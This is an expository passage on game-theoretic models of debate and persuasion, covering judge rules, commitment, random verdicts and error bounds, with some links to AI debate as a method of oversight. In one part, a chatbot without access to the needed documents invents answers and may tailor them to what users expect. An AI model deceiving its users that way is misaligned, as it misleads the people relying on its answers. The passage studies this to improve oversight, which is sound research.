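Unravelling also fails if the judge can't tell whether a silent debater is hiding evidence or has none. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, modelled an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Both sides can submit verifiable evidence, but the arbitrator can't verify how much either side knows. As Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) summarise the model in *Debates and Decisions*, each side may or may not learn whether the right amount is above or below a given level, and in one equilibrium each reports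 only the news that helps it. Shin found a class of equilibria in which the arbitrator can follow a simple rule based only on a probability distribution over the possible amounts.

A small example shows how a judge should treat silence in such cases. Suppose a machine part is equally likely to work or to be broken. If it works, its defender can prove this with probability 0.5. If it is broken, its critic can prove that with probability 0.8. Both sides are silent in 35% of cases: 25% in which the part works and 10% in which it is broken. Silence from both therefore favours the defender, and the burden of proof in effect falls on the critic, who was more likely to have evidence. A judge who rules for the defender whenever both are silent is wrong in 10% of all cases, compared with 17.5% for a judge who tosses a coin.

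### Five facts and time for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein asked how a judge should decide when the debaters know everything but there isn't time to hear it all. In one of their examples, debater A argues that television channel A is better than channel B, and debater B argues the opposite. An expert has reported which channel has the better programmes on each of the five weekdays, and the channel that wins more days is better overall. Both debaters have read all five reports, but the judge has read none.

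The debaters can cite only reports that favour their own side, and they can't lie about them. The judge hears two arguments in total. There are 32 scenarios, one for each way the five days could go, and all mistakes count equally. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that produces the fewest mistakes under each of three procedures. The table also gives the judge's error, which here is the chance that the wrong side wins if all scenarios are equally likely.

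| Procedure | Fewest mistakes in 32 scenarios | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| Only A speaks and cites two days | 4 | 12.5% |
| A and B each cite one day simultaneously | 5 | 15.6% |
| A cites a day, then B answers with one | 3 | 9.4% |

If only A speaks, the obvious rule is to accept any two days. This produces ten mistakes, one for each scenario in which A is ahead on exactly two days. The best rule requires A to cite either two days from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or both Thursday and Friday. If A is ahead on at least three days, two of them must be in the same group, so A never loses a debate it deserves to win. It wins undeservedly only in the four scenarios where it is ahead on exactly two days and both are in the same group.

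Simultaneous debate does worse, even though the judge now hears from both sides. One optimal rule treats the week as a circle, so that Friday is next to Monday, and declares A the winner unless B cites a day next to A's. Suppose A is ahead only on Monday and Tuesday. If A cites Monday, B needs Friday to win, and if A cites Tuesday, B needs Wednesday. B has to guess, as in matching pennies. In equilibrium A picks Monday or Tuesday at random, B picks Wednesday or Friday at random, and A wins half the time, though B deserves to win. In ten scenarios each side wins half the time, which adds up to five mistakes. In the other 22, the right side always wins.

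When A speaks first and B can reply, this rule is optimal:

| A cites | B wins only by answering with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

A wins if it is ahead on some day and on every day that would count as an answer to that day. This rule picks the wrong winner in three scenarios. A wins when it should lose if it is ahead only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday, and it loses when it should win if it is ahead only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

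No sequential rule makes fewer than three mistakes. Each opening with only one successful answer causes one mistake, in the scenario where A is ahead on just the two days named in the opening and the answer. With two such openings, A can use them to win at most six of the ten scenarios in which it is ahead on exactly three days, and each of the other three openings adds at most one more. A therefore loses undeservedly in at least one scenario, which is the third mistake. With fewer such openings, A loses more of these scenarios undeservedly, and three or more such openings already produce three mistakes. An opening with no successful answer would cause five.

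Most of the benefit comes from the judge's inferences. A judge who took the sequential debate literally would hear one day cited for each side in 30 of the 32 scenarios, count a tie and toss a coin, making 15 mistakes on average.

### Why the reply has to fit the argument

Under the best sequential rule, A wins if A cites Monday and B answers with Wednesday. A also wins if A cites Wednesday and B answers with Monday, so neither day is stronger than the other. All five reports carry the same weight, and none gives any information about another.

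The explanation is that B's choice of day reveals which days B couldn't cite. After A cites Monday, B could win by citing Tuesday, so citing any other day shows that Tuesday went to A. Glazer and Rubinstein calculate what the judge should then believe in equilibrium. If B answers with Tuesday, the probability that A deserves to win is only 0.2. If B answers with Wednesday, A has Monday and Tuesday and needs only one of the two remaining days, so the probability is 0.75. If B answers with Thursday or Friday, A has Wednesday too and certainly deserves to win.

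Every optimal rule in their model has this property. An optimal rule allows at most eight successful answers, as in the table, but five days form ten pairs, so in at least one pair neither day is a successful answer to the other.

People seem to expect something similar. Glazer and Rubinstein told 58 students that an opponent had cited Tuesday's report, and asked whether Wednesday's or Thursday's would be the better reply. About 69% chose Wednesday. Another 38 students had to answer evidence that education had declined in Bangkok with evidence that it had improved in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein observe in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* that people in a debate often mean more than they literally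 say.

These answers don't show that people use good rules. The students were choosing arguments rather than judging them, and the rule their answers suggest performs poorly. If B must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East, the judge makes seven mistakes, more than under the best one-speaker rule. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that real rules have to be easy to state in ordinary language, which excludes anything like the table above.

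The three remaining mistakes depend on what the debaters are allowed to say. If A could claim three days without proving them, and B won only by disproving one, the judge would never be wrong. This format takes two moves and requires proof of at most one fact. A's claim would resemble the high-level claims that Kovařík and Carey left out of feature debate. Letting debaters concede a day to their opponent can also remove every mistake.

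### Does the judge have to commit?

So far the judge has announced a rule for choosing the winner and followed it. A judge who can't commit to a rule will pick whichever debater seems more likely to deserve the win after the debate. The debaters will anticipate this, so a rule that looks good in advance may fail.

The best sequential rule still holds when the judge is a third player who can't commit to it. Glazer and Rubinstein describe an equilibrium in which this judge reaches exactly the verdicts in the table. A raises the first argument that B can't answer or, if there is none, the first that supports A. B gives its first successful answer or, if it has none, the first day in its favour. Given these strategies, the verdict always goes to the side the judge believes is more likely to deserve it. The judge's probabilities of 0.2 and 0.75 come from this equilibrium.

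But the same game has a less accurate equilibrium, which Glazer and Rubinstein consider particularly natural. Each debater cites the earliest day it can, though B looks first at the days after A's, and the judge treats skipping a day as an admission of being behind on it. A then wins whenever it is ahead on Monday, even if it is ahead on no other day, and the judge makes seven mistakes. Committing to a rule in advance wouldn't let the judge improve on the best equilibrium, but it would let the judge rule out this worse one.

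Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) and Sher (2011) later found conditions under which a judge who hears evidence gains nothing from commitment or from randomising the verdict. Kamenica and Lin (2025) mention these results in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, which is about commitment by the speaker. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor can say anything, the judge ignores the prosecutor and acquits everyone. If the prosecutor can commit to a test that flags all the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent, the judge convicts 60% of defendants. The judge is wrong about 30% of defendants either way, so the prosecutor gains and the judge does not.

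### An expert and a quack

Unlike the debaters in *Debates and Decisions*, who can't lie about the facts, those in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. One debater is an expert who knows the truth, and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it. Each knows its own role, but the judge considers both equally likely to be the expert. The judge wants to pick the expert, and each debater wants only to be picked.

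The truth is a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and the debaters each name a number simultaneously. The judge has a private estimate that misses the truth by at most ε, with all errors in that range equally likely. A claim is plausible if it lies within ε of this estimate, so the judge can rule out any implausible claim but can't be sure that a plausible one is true. Hörner and Onuchic compare this to knowing that Roman numerals had no zero, which exposes some fake historians but not all.

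In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number uniformly at random. The expert's claim is always plausible, so if only one claim is plausible the judge has found the expert. If both are, the judge has learned nothing about which debater is which. Both debaters name every number equally often, and the private estimate fits both claims equally well. The judge then picks the quack half the time, whatever tie-breaking rule it follows. Both claims are plausible with probability ε − ε²/3, so the judge's error, the chance of picking the quack, is

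ε/2 − ε²/6.

This is 0.33 for ε = 1, 0.21 for ε = 0.5 and 0.05 for ε = 0.1. The expert tells the truth no matter how little the judge knows, but a judge who knows little often can't recognise the truth.

The tie-breaking rule still matters, because it determines whether the quack is willing to pick numbers uniformly. When ε = 0.5, a quack who says 0 has a plausible claim half the time, while a quack who says 1 has a plausible claim only a quarter of the time, since most truths are far from 1. If the judge tossed a coin between plausible claims, the quack would always say 0 and win 25% of debates.

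To prevent this, the judge favours whichever of two plausible claims is further from 0. Under one suitable rule, the judge picks that claim with a probability that rises from 1/2, when both claims are close to 0, to 5/6, when it is at −1 or 1. A plausible quack then wins 5/12 of the time if it said 0 and 5/6 of the time if it said 1. Multiplying each figure by the quack's chance of being plausible gives 5/24, about 0.21, in both cases. The quack does equally well with every number, so it has no reason to prefer moderate ones. The rule reduces the judge's error by about four percentage points compared with tossing a coin.

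This bias doesn't tempt the expert to exaggerate. An honest expert already wins whenever the quack's claim is implausible, so a lie could help only when both claims are plausible. In those cases, the judge sees exactly what it would see if a quack had named the expert's number by luck and the opponent's number were the truth. Switching to another number would therefore help the expert only if it also helped the quack, and the quack has nothing to gain from switching.

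### Why neither commitment nor a longer debate helps

Once the expert tells the truth, the judge and the quack are playing a separate zero-sum game, because the judge errs exactly when it picks the quack. By the minimax theorem, the judge gains nothing by announcing its strategy first.

Hörner and Onuchic extend this to every way of questioning the two debaters. Suppose the judge commits to a procedure that asks each debater what it knows and whether it is the expert. The quack can always claim to be the expert and make up an answer. However the judge decides between two self-declared experts, some way of making up answers wins at least as often as the quack wins in the simple game. The quack will therefore confess only if confessing gives it at least that chance of winning. So no procedure, including a debate of many rounds, can reduce the judge's error below ε/2 − ε²/6.

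Longer debates can even do harm. If the debaters speak in turn and ε is below 1/4, every equilibrium with a truthful expert is worse for the judge than the equilibrium in which they speak simultaneously. A likely reason is that a quack who speaks second can stay close to what the expert has just said.

This is a strong result, but it relies on the judge having to pick one of the two. If the judge could commit to picking neither, it could find out exactly who the expert was, since both debaters know. The result also assumes that the debaters can't prove anything, so further rounds add nothing. It therefore doesn't conflict with proposals such as Irving and colleagues', in which a long exchange ends in a claim small enough for the judge to check.

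As in the television example, the good equilibrium isn't the only one. In another, the debaters send messages unrelated to the truth and the judge picks at random, so the judge is wrong half the time. A judge who is indifferent between two plausible claims also has no incentive of its own to apply the tie-breaking rule precisely.

### Unequal debaters and chatbots

If the judge already favours one debater, that debater becomes more cautious when it is the quack. With ε = 0.5 and a two-thirds chance that the first debater is the expert, the first debater, as a quack, names only numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, while the second, as a quack, still uses the whole range. The judge's error falls to 0.16. When both debaters have some expertise, the better informed one still reports honestly if its opponent has only a noisier copy of the same information. The proof no longer works if the two have independent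 information about the truth, which may be the more realistic case for two AI systems with access to different sources.

Hörner and Onuchic apply the model mainly to people comparing answers from two chatbots, only one of which has the documents or tools the question requires. In this equilibrium, all the invented answers come from the chatbot without them, and it doesn't tailor those answers to the user's expectations. Tailoring increases if one chatbot starts with a better reputation, or if correct answers are usually close to what a user would guess. Rewarding the chatbots according to the user's belief about which is better informed, rather than which one the user chooses, would also encourage tailoring, because two plausible answers would then have to receive the same reward. These are predictions for future tests.

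The chance of picking the quack overstates the harm in one respect, because a quack who fools the judge has named a number within 2ε of the truth. A well-informed judge's mistakes are therefore small.

### What the judge must know

| Model | Evidence | What the judge must know | Is commitment needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts, sophisticated judge | Verifiable | What evidence the parties could show and what they want | No |
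| Milgrom and Roberts, opposed parties | Verifiable | Very little | No |
| Shin | Verifiable, but not how much each side knows | The prior and each side's motives | No |
| Glazer and Rubinstein | Verifiable | The prior, the debaters' motives and, without commitment, their strategies | Only to exclude worse equilibria |
| Hörner and Onuchic | Cheap talk, plus the judge's own estimate | The prior, its own accuracy and both strategies | Only to exclude worse equilibria |

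Commitment can reduce how much the judge has to think during the debate. A judge who has announced the weekday rule only has to look up the verdict in a table. The table's designer had to know the prior and the debaters' motives, but the judge doesn't have to work out what B's silence on Tuesday implies. Without commitment, the judge has to make these inferences in every debate, and they depend on correct beliefs about how the debaters play. Heckett and Conitzer's judge, like the weekday judge, announces its rule in advance.

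If those beliefs are wrong, drawing inferences can be worse than drawing none. In the machine example, suppose the judge still thinks the critic can prove a fault with probability 0.8, but the true figure is 0.2. The judge treats silence from both sides as a sign that the part works, and is wrong in 40% of all cases. A judge who tossed a coin after silence would be wrong in 32.5%, and one who knew the true figure would rule against the part and be wrong in 25%. A judge of AI systems much more capable than itself could easily make this mistake, because it has no reliable way to tell what evidence those systems could have found.

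## Distinguishing games: hidden scenarios, announced rules and random play

The best rule for the weekday debate depends on what each debater could have cited in every possible week. Heckett and Conitzer extend this approach to any finite list of scenarios and arguments. They find that, counterintuitively, a judge can become more accurate by leaving some verdicts to chance and less accurate when the right side has more arguments.

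### The judge's list and the announced rule

The judge knows every possible scenario, its probability and the arguments available in it, but not which scenario is true. Before the debate, it commits to a rule that sets debater 1's chance of winning for each possible pair of arguments, and debater 2 wins otherwise.

Chance then picks a scenario. Each debater makes one argument without seeing the other's, and the judge applies the rule. A debater can always stay silent, so it always has a move. Its payoff depends only on whether it wins.

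In the common-knowledge game, each debater knows what the other could say. To get the payoff table for one scenario, we take the announced table and cross out the rows and columns of arguments that the debaters don't have. What remains is a zero-sum game with its own value, w(s), which is the wrong debater's chance of winning in scenario s. If P(s) is the scenario's probability and L(s) is what the judge loses when the wrong debater wins, then

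judge's error = the sum over all scenarios of P(s) × L(s) × w(s).

Suppose that a company has to decide whether to release a program. Debater 1 argues for release and debater 2 against. The program is safe with probability 0.9, and blocking a safe program costs the company 1. It is flawed with probability 0.1, and releasing a flawed program costs 20. If the wrong debater wins 10% of the time when the program is safe and 5% of the time when it is flawed, the error is

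0.9 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.19.

This figure is an expected loss, not a probability. The flawed program accounts for more than half of it, even though flaws are rare and the judge assesses them more accurately.

The tables for different scenarios share entries, so the judge can't help a debater in only one scenario. If the judge changes an entry in debater 1's favour, debater 1 does at least as well as before in every scenario, including the ones it should lose.

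### Two debaters who look alike

In the release example, the judge can tell the debaters apart by what they argue for, and may have good reason to trust one side more. In a distinguishing game, it has no such clue. A fair coin decides which debater gets the right side and which gets the wrong side, and every wrong verdict costs 1. The error is now the average, over all scenarios, of

½ × (debater 1's chance of winning when debater 2 is right + debater 2's chance of winning when debater 1 is right).

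The judge's error is the probability that the wrong debater wins. If the error is 0.05, the judge picks the right side in 95% of debates. This is an average over scenarios, so it can be low even if the judge does no better than a coin toss in a rare scenario.

A judge who always picks debater 1 has an error of ½. But the best rule can treat the debaters unequally, and in one example below it ignores debater 2's argument.

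### Debaters who can't see each other's options

In the private-information game, each debater knows which arguments it can make and whether it is on the right side, but not what its opponent could say. We can no longer solve each scenario separately, because a debater that can't tell two scenarios apart has to play the same way in both.

Heckett and Conitzer therefore use two Bayesian games, each covering all the scenarios at once. Debater 1 is right in one game, and debater 2 is right in the other. The error is

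½ × (the value to debater 1 of the game in which debater 2 is right + the value to debater 2 of the game in which debater 1 is right).

The error is again the probability that the wrong debater wins. The debaters' knowledge of their own roles matters because they can use it to infer something about the opponent. For example, a debater on the right side may expect to face someone with few arguments. Sometimes a debater can infer even more from its own arguments. If both debaters can always identify the scenario this way, hiding the options makes no difference, and the private-information game has the same error as the common-knowledge game.

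The general game has no private-information version, because different equilibria could give different errors. Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios. Debater 1 should win in the first, where Debater 2 can only argue p, and Debater 2 should win in the second, where it can only argue q. Debater 1 can argue x or y in both, and can't tell which scenario it is in. Under the judge's rule, x beats p but loses to q, while y loses to p but beats q. Debater 1 wins half the time with either argument, so both choices are equilibria. But the judge is always right if Debater 1 chooses x and always wrong if it chooses y. Splitting a distinguishing game by role avoids this problem, because the same debater is then wrong throughout each game, and the value of the game determines how often that debater wins.

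### Two economists and an irrelevant rule

Heckett and Conitzer illustrate the framework with a politician who is considering a higher minimum wage. The politician wants to know whether past increases went with higher or lower productivity, but has no time to examine them all. Two economists, one for the increase and one against it, know every case. Each submits four cases, and the politician checks all eight. An economist who submits a case that doesn't support their side loses immediately.

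The politician recognises 200 historical periods, such as Japan from 1960 to 1980, and believes that 40 of them included an increase in the minimum wage. Of these, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. The politician doesn't know which economist has the 32, and considers every way of distributing the cases over the 200 periods equally likely. The economist with more cases is right by definition. Both economists are experts, so each can be expected to know what the other could cite, which makes this a common-knowledge game.

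Both economists can easily find four cases, so the politician learns nothing from counting what they submit. But the economist with 32 cases has much more choice over which four to submit, and the politician can design a rule to exploit this. For example, the politician could announce that cases from countries with seven-letter names, such as Germany or Ireland, will count for more. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that qualify.

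Suppose a simple rule of this kind gives the win to whoever submits more cases from countries with seven-letter names, and a coin toss breaks ties. Each economist's dominant strategy is then to submit as many such cases as possible, up to four. The table shows the judge's error for different shares of qualifying cases, assuming that each case qualifies independently with the same probability.

| Share of cases that qualify | Judge's error |
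|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.32 |

Without the rule, the error is 0.5. If very few cases qualify, both economists usually have none. If half qualify, the economist with only 8 cases can still often find four. The criterion works best when usually only the stronger side can meet it.

The error also depends on the gap between the two sides. If the economists had 22 and 18 cases instead of 32 and 8, the error with a one-in-ten criterion would rise from 0.10 to 0.42.

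Just as the grouping of weekdays helped the judge in the television debate, an irrelevant property can help a judge who hears only one speaker. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) analyses the same problem for any five facts. It shows that a simpler rule, which requires two neighbouring facts from a fixed list, makes only one more mistake than the grouping. It also suggests that a grouping can seem natural if the groups are familiar. For example, if the five facts are the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, the judge could require opinions from two people of the same gender.

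The economists' example is also strong because each economist submits a set of four cases rather than a single case. One can form 35,960 sets of four from 32 cases, but only 70 from 8 cases. So one side has four times as many cases as the other but more than 500 times as many possible submissions, and a cleverly designed rule can use the larger ratio to get the error far below 0.10.

This method works only if the criterion is unrelated to which side a case supports. If countries with seven-letter names happened to be those where higher minimum wages went with higher productivity, the rule would favour one economist regardless of who had more cases. Cases must also be hard to invent or alter. Debaters cannot change which countries raised their minimum wage, but a debater who argues in ordinary words can rephrase the same point to meet almost any criterion. The rule also identifies the side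 with more cases to choose from, and this is the right side only if true claims have more arguments for them. Heckett and Conitzer expect that they generally do. If the wrong side has more facts that are verifiable but misleading, the rule would reward that side.

### Asking the economists to pick a sample

The judge could also use the economists' rivalry to get a fair sample of the evidence. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who wants a small, representative sample from a population. Two parties with opposite interests can rank everything in the population, but the planner can't. One party divides the population into piles, and the other picks one item from each pile. With suitable pile sizes, no feasible procedure produces a more representative sample. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the method to select juries and choose test cases from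 thousands of similar lawsuits.

In the economists' debate, the politician could give both economists a list of the 40 relevant cases. The economist who favours the increase would sort them into one pile of four and four piles of eight, leaving four cases out. The opponent would then pick one case from each pile, always choosing one that goes against the increase if the pile has one.

If 32 cases support the increase, the first economist leaves out four of the eight unfavourable ones and puts the other four in one pile. The opponent can pick an unfavourable case from that pile but has to pick favourable ones from the other four piles. The sample is four to one in favour, the same ratio as in the full list. If only eight cases support the increase, the first economist can fill just one pile with them, and the sample is one to four. The politician checks five cases instead of eight and always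 identifies the right side.

This perfect result requires a better informed judge. The politician in the original example recognises the 200 periods but doesn't know which 40 included an increase, so couldn't draw up the list.

### A debate modelled on rock-paper-scissors

The economists' table of arguments would have about 65 million rows and as many columns. Heckett and Conitzer use much smaller distinguishing games to study the effects of randomness. One has four scenarios and four arguments, here called rock, paper, scissors and X.

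| Probability | The right debater has | The wrong debater has |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Paper | Rock |
| 0.3 | Scissors | Paper |
| 0.3 | Rock | Scissors |
| 0.1 | Rock, paper and scissors | Rock, paper, scissors and X |

The debaters know the scenario and the judge doesn't. Suppose the judge announces the following rule, where each entry is debater 1's chance of winning.

| Debater 1 plays | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against X | Against silence |
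|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| **X** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| **Silence** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The top left part of the table is ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with a coin toss for ties. X ties with every argument, and silence loses to every argument.

In nine debates out of ten, each debater has only one argument, and the right debater's argument beats the wrong debater's, so these debates add nothing to the judge's error.

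In the remaining scenario, both debaters have a choice. If the right debater always played rock, its opponent would play paper and win. The same problem arises with any other fixed choice, so the right debater plays rock, paper and scissors with probability ⅓ each. The wrong debater then wins at most half the time, whatever it plays, and it can guarantee half by playing X. The value is therefore ½, and the judge's error over all scenarios is 0.1 × ½ = 0.05.

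No other rule has a lower error. In the scenario with a choice, the wrong debater has every argument that the right debater has, plus X. Suppose that under some rule debater 1 would win with probability v if both sides had only rock, paper and scissors. Having X as well, debater 1 wins with probability at least v when it is the wrong debater. Likewise, debater 2 wins with probability at least 1 − v when it is the wrong debater. These probabilities average at least ½, so the error is at least 0.05.

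### Why a predictable argument costs the judge more

Heckett and Conitzer prove that the judge couldn't get the same result with a rule that lets both debaters choose definite arguments. In this game, any rule with a pure-strategy equilibrium in every scenario has an error of at least 0.1, twice that of the rule above.

This is because a wrong debater can copy a definite argument. Suppose that, under some rule, the right debater plays rock in the scenario with a choice and wins with probability p. Its opponent can use any of the four arguments or stay silent, so rock wins with probability at least p against every reply. In another scenario, the wrong debater's only argument is rock and its opponent has only paper or silence, so the wrong debater can also win with probability at least p by playing rock. The same holds for paper and scissors, because each is the wrong debater's only argument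 in some scenario. And if the right debater can do well by staying silent, so can a wrong debater in any scenario.

The scenario that the judge gets wrong in this way is three times as likely as the one it gets right. If p is the same for both debaters, the total error is at least

0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.1 + 0.2p.

This is smallest when p is 0. The judge then does best to give up on the scenario with a choice, for example by letting X beat everything else. The wrong debater always wins that scenario by playing X, but the right debater still wins the other three, so the error is exactly 0.1.

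Random play avoids the trade-off. A right debater who has rock, paper and scissors can switch between them unpredictably, which a wrong debater who has only rock can't do. The judge sees only one argument from each debater and applies the table, so it doesn't need to recognise the mixture. It only has to choose a table that gives an advantage to a debater with several arguments.

Random arguments are different from random verdicts, although the rule above produces both. In this game the judge could avoid random verdicts by giving debater 1 every tie between identical arguments and making X lose to rock, paper and scissors. The debaters would still have to randomise their arguments. In the scenario with a choice, debater 1 would then win two-thirds of the time whether it was right or wrong, and the average error would still be 0.05.

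### When the judge should leave the verdict to chance

In a slightly different game, random verdicts do help. Heckett and Conitzer reduce the probability of the scenario with a choice from 0.1 to 0.06 and assign the other 0.04 to a fifth scenario, in which the right debater has only X and the wrong debater has rock, paper and scissors.

The judge now faces a dilemma, because X is available only to the wrong debater in one scenario and is the right debater's only argument in another. Let t be the chance that X beats rock, paper or scissors. The rest of the table stays the same.

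In the new scenario, the right debater plays X and loses with probability 1 − t. In the scenario with a choice, the wrong debater can play X and win with probability t, or play rock-paper-scissors and win half the time. It picks whichever is better. The judge's error is therefore

0.06 × (the larger of t and ½) + 0.04 × (1 − t).

| Chance that X beats rock, paper or scissors | Judge's error |
|---|---|
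| 0 | 0.07 |
| ½ | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.06 |

Raising t from 0 to ½ helps the right debater who has only X. It doesn't help the wrong debater in the scenario with a choice, who can already win half the time without X. Above ½, the wrong debater switches to X, and each further increase does more harm than good. The best value of t in this table is ½, at which the judge tosses a coin.

A judge who never uses chance can do a little better than 0.06 with stranger rules, such as one under which silence sometimes beats X. But Heckett and Conitzer prove that no all-or-nothing rule has an error below 0.056. Their proof takes the two less likely scenarios, each with the roles both ways round, divides these four cases into two pairs, and shows that each pair adds at least 0.028 to the error. No single rule can reach both minimums, because one requires the judge to favour debater 2 when both debaters are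 silent and the other requires the judge to favour debater 1. The smallest error an all-or-nothing rule can achieve is 0.058.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a judge who decides whether to accept a single speaker's request after seeing some evidence never needs random verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts some statements with a probability between 0 and 1, and consider all the speakers who would choose a statement with the lowest such probability. If at least half of them (weighted by how likely each is) deserve to succeed, the judge can raise that probability to the next level it uses, or to 1 if there is none, without making more mistakes. If fewer than half do, it can lower the probability to 0. The judge can repeat this until every verdict is certain.

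The argument fails with two debaters. In the example above, the coin-toss value of X is best because the wrong debater can already win half the time by using the same arguments as the right debater. This probability of one half comes from the competition between the debaters, not from an entry the judge wrote in the table as the probability of accepting a particular statement, and the judge can't change it to 0 or 1 as it could with a single speaker.

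Chance can still help a judge who hears only one speaker, if it decides which claim the judge checks. In an earlier model, from 2004, that Glazer and Rubinstein compare with this one, the speaker first makes unsupported claims and the judge then picks one to check. Choosing at random often makes the judge more accurate. The speaker doesn't know which claim will need evidence, so the judge can learn even from claims it doesn't have time to check.

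These propositions show that random verdicts and random arguments can help, but they don't show that the benefit is usually large. In the example, randomizing the verdict reduces the error by less than one percentage point. Heckett and Conitzer chose the probabilities and arguments to prove that the differences exist, and don't estimate how often they would arise in actual debates.

### How extra arguments can mislead the right side

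In a common-knowledge game, giving the right debater more arguments can't raise the judge's error. Suppose the right debater gains an argument in some scenario, and the judge keeps its old rule. The right debater knows which scenario it is in, so it can ignore the new argument and play as before. It therefore wins at least as often, and the judge's error is no higher. The judge might lower the error further by changing its rule to use the new argument. For the same reason, extra arguments for the wrong debater can't lower the error.

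In a private-information game, Heckett and Conitzer find that extra arguments for the right side can do harm. They start with three equally likely scenarios, in which the right debater has paper against rock, scissors against paper, or rock against scissors. The judge uses the rock-paper-scissors rule. Each debater can see only its own argument, but the right debater plays it and wins, so the error is 0.

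Suppose instead that the right debater has all three arguments in every scenario, while the wrong debater still has one. The right debater always has the argument that would beat its opponent, but no longer knows which one it is. Before, it could infer from having paper that its opponent had rock, but now it has the same arguments in every scenario and can't infer anything from them. If the judge keeps the rock-paper-scissors rule, the right debater can do no better than guess, and the error rises from 0 to ½.

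The judge can reduce the damage by changing the rule. It could declare debater 1 the winner if debater 1 plays rock, and declare debater 2 the winner otherwise. If debater 1 is right, it always has rock and always wins. If debater 2 is right, it loses only when debater 1 has rock, which happens a third of the time. The error is

½ × 0 + ½ × ⅓ = 1/6.

This rule does not depend on what debater 2 says, yet no rule has a lower error. Heckett and Conitzer prove this by comparing the game with an imaginary debate in which both debaters have all three arguments. Under any rule, debater 1 wins this debate with some probability v in equilibrium, and debater 2 wins with probability 1 − v.

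A wrong debater in the real game can borrow its strategy from the imaginary debate. If that strategy plays rock 60% of the time, a wrong debater that has rock plays it 60% of the time and otherwise stays silent. It does the same with paper and scissors, using their own percentages. Each argument is available in one of the three scenarios, so on average the wrong debater plays each one a third as often as in the imaginary debate. The right debater can't tell the scenarios apart, so it can't adjust to what its opponent has. The wrong debater therefore wins at least a third as often as in the imaginary debate, which means at least v/3 of the time as debater 1 and at least (1 − v)/3 as debater 2. Averaged over the coin toss that assigns the roles, it wins at least 1/6 of the time.

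The harm comes from the right debater no longer knowing which of its three arguments will win, not from having all three. If it had all three and could also see its opponent's, it would pick the winning one every time and the error would return to 0. It can't solve this by ignoring two of its arguments, since it doesn't know which two.

This fits a result by Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), who prove in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* that, for a broad class of zero-sum games, more information can't hurt the player who receives it.

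Without the zero-sum condition, information can hurt the players who get it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example in which two players guess in turn whether a card is red or black, and the second hears the first player's guess. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they guess differently, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to guess the other colour, and each wins $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2 each. Information makes both worse off, which can't happen when one player's loss is the other's gain.

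In a debate, a designer who could choose what each debater learned would inform only the side that is right. In a distinguishing game, the designer doesn't know which side is right, so has to inform both or neither. Informing both reduces the error from 1/6 to 0 in the rock-paper-scissors example, but in other games it might help the wrong side more. Two copies of the same AI system with access to the same documents would probably come close to common knowledge without the designer's help.

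### Rules for debates with turns

A debate with turns fits this framework if each argument is a complete plan, as in the table of four plans in the two-by-two example. But a judge of such a debate can't choose every entry in the table freely.

Suppose the first debater opens with a. The second debater might be following the plan "always c" or the plan "c after a, d after b". In both cases, the judge hears a and then c. It never learns what the second debater would have said after b, so it can't reward one of these plans more than the other. The table has eight entries, but the judge can set only four chances of winning, one for each possible exchange.

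The restriction becomes more severe in larger debates. With ten openings and ten replies to each, the judge could hear only a hundred exchanges, far fewer than the second debater's ten billion plans. A rule that works well in the unrestricted table may require the judge to distinguish plans that look identical in the debate. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how low the error can go when the judge can't enforce every rule.

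## How low the error can go, and how hard the best rule is to find

The rock-paper-scissors games have only a few arguments, and even under the best rule the judge picks the wrong debater in one debate out of twenty. A judge can do much better when the right debater has many more arguments than the wrong one. Heckett and Conitzer prove upper limits on the error in this case, using rules that the judge draws at random. They also prove that no fast method is likely to find the best rule in every game.

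### Highlighting arguments at random

Take a distinguishing game in which the debaters know each other's options. Before the debate, the judge builds its rule in three steps.

1. It goes through the list of arguments once for each debater and highlights each argument with a small fixed probability. It may highlight an argument for one debater and not for the other.
2. For every pair made up of one highlighted argument from each debater, it tosses a coin and writes the winner into the table.
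3. In the rest of the table, a highlighted argument beats a plain one, and two plain arguments give each debater an even chance. Silence counts as plain.

The judge then announces the finished table. Suppose there are three arguments, a, b and c, and the judge has highlighted b and c for debater 1 and a and c for debater 2. Each entry in the table is debater 1's chance of winning.

| | Debater 2 plays a (highlighted) | Debater 2 plays b | Debater 2 plays c (highlighted) |
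|---|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 plays a** | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| **Debater 1 plays b (highlighted)** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Debater 1 plays c (highlighted)** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

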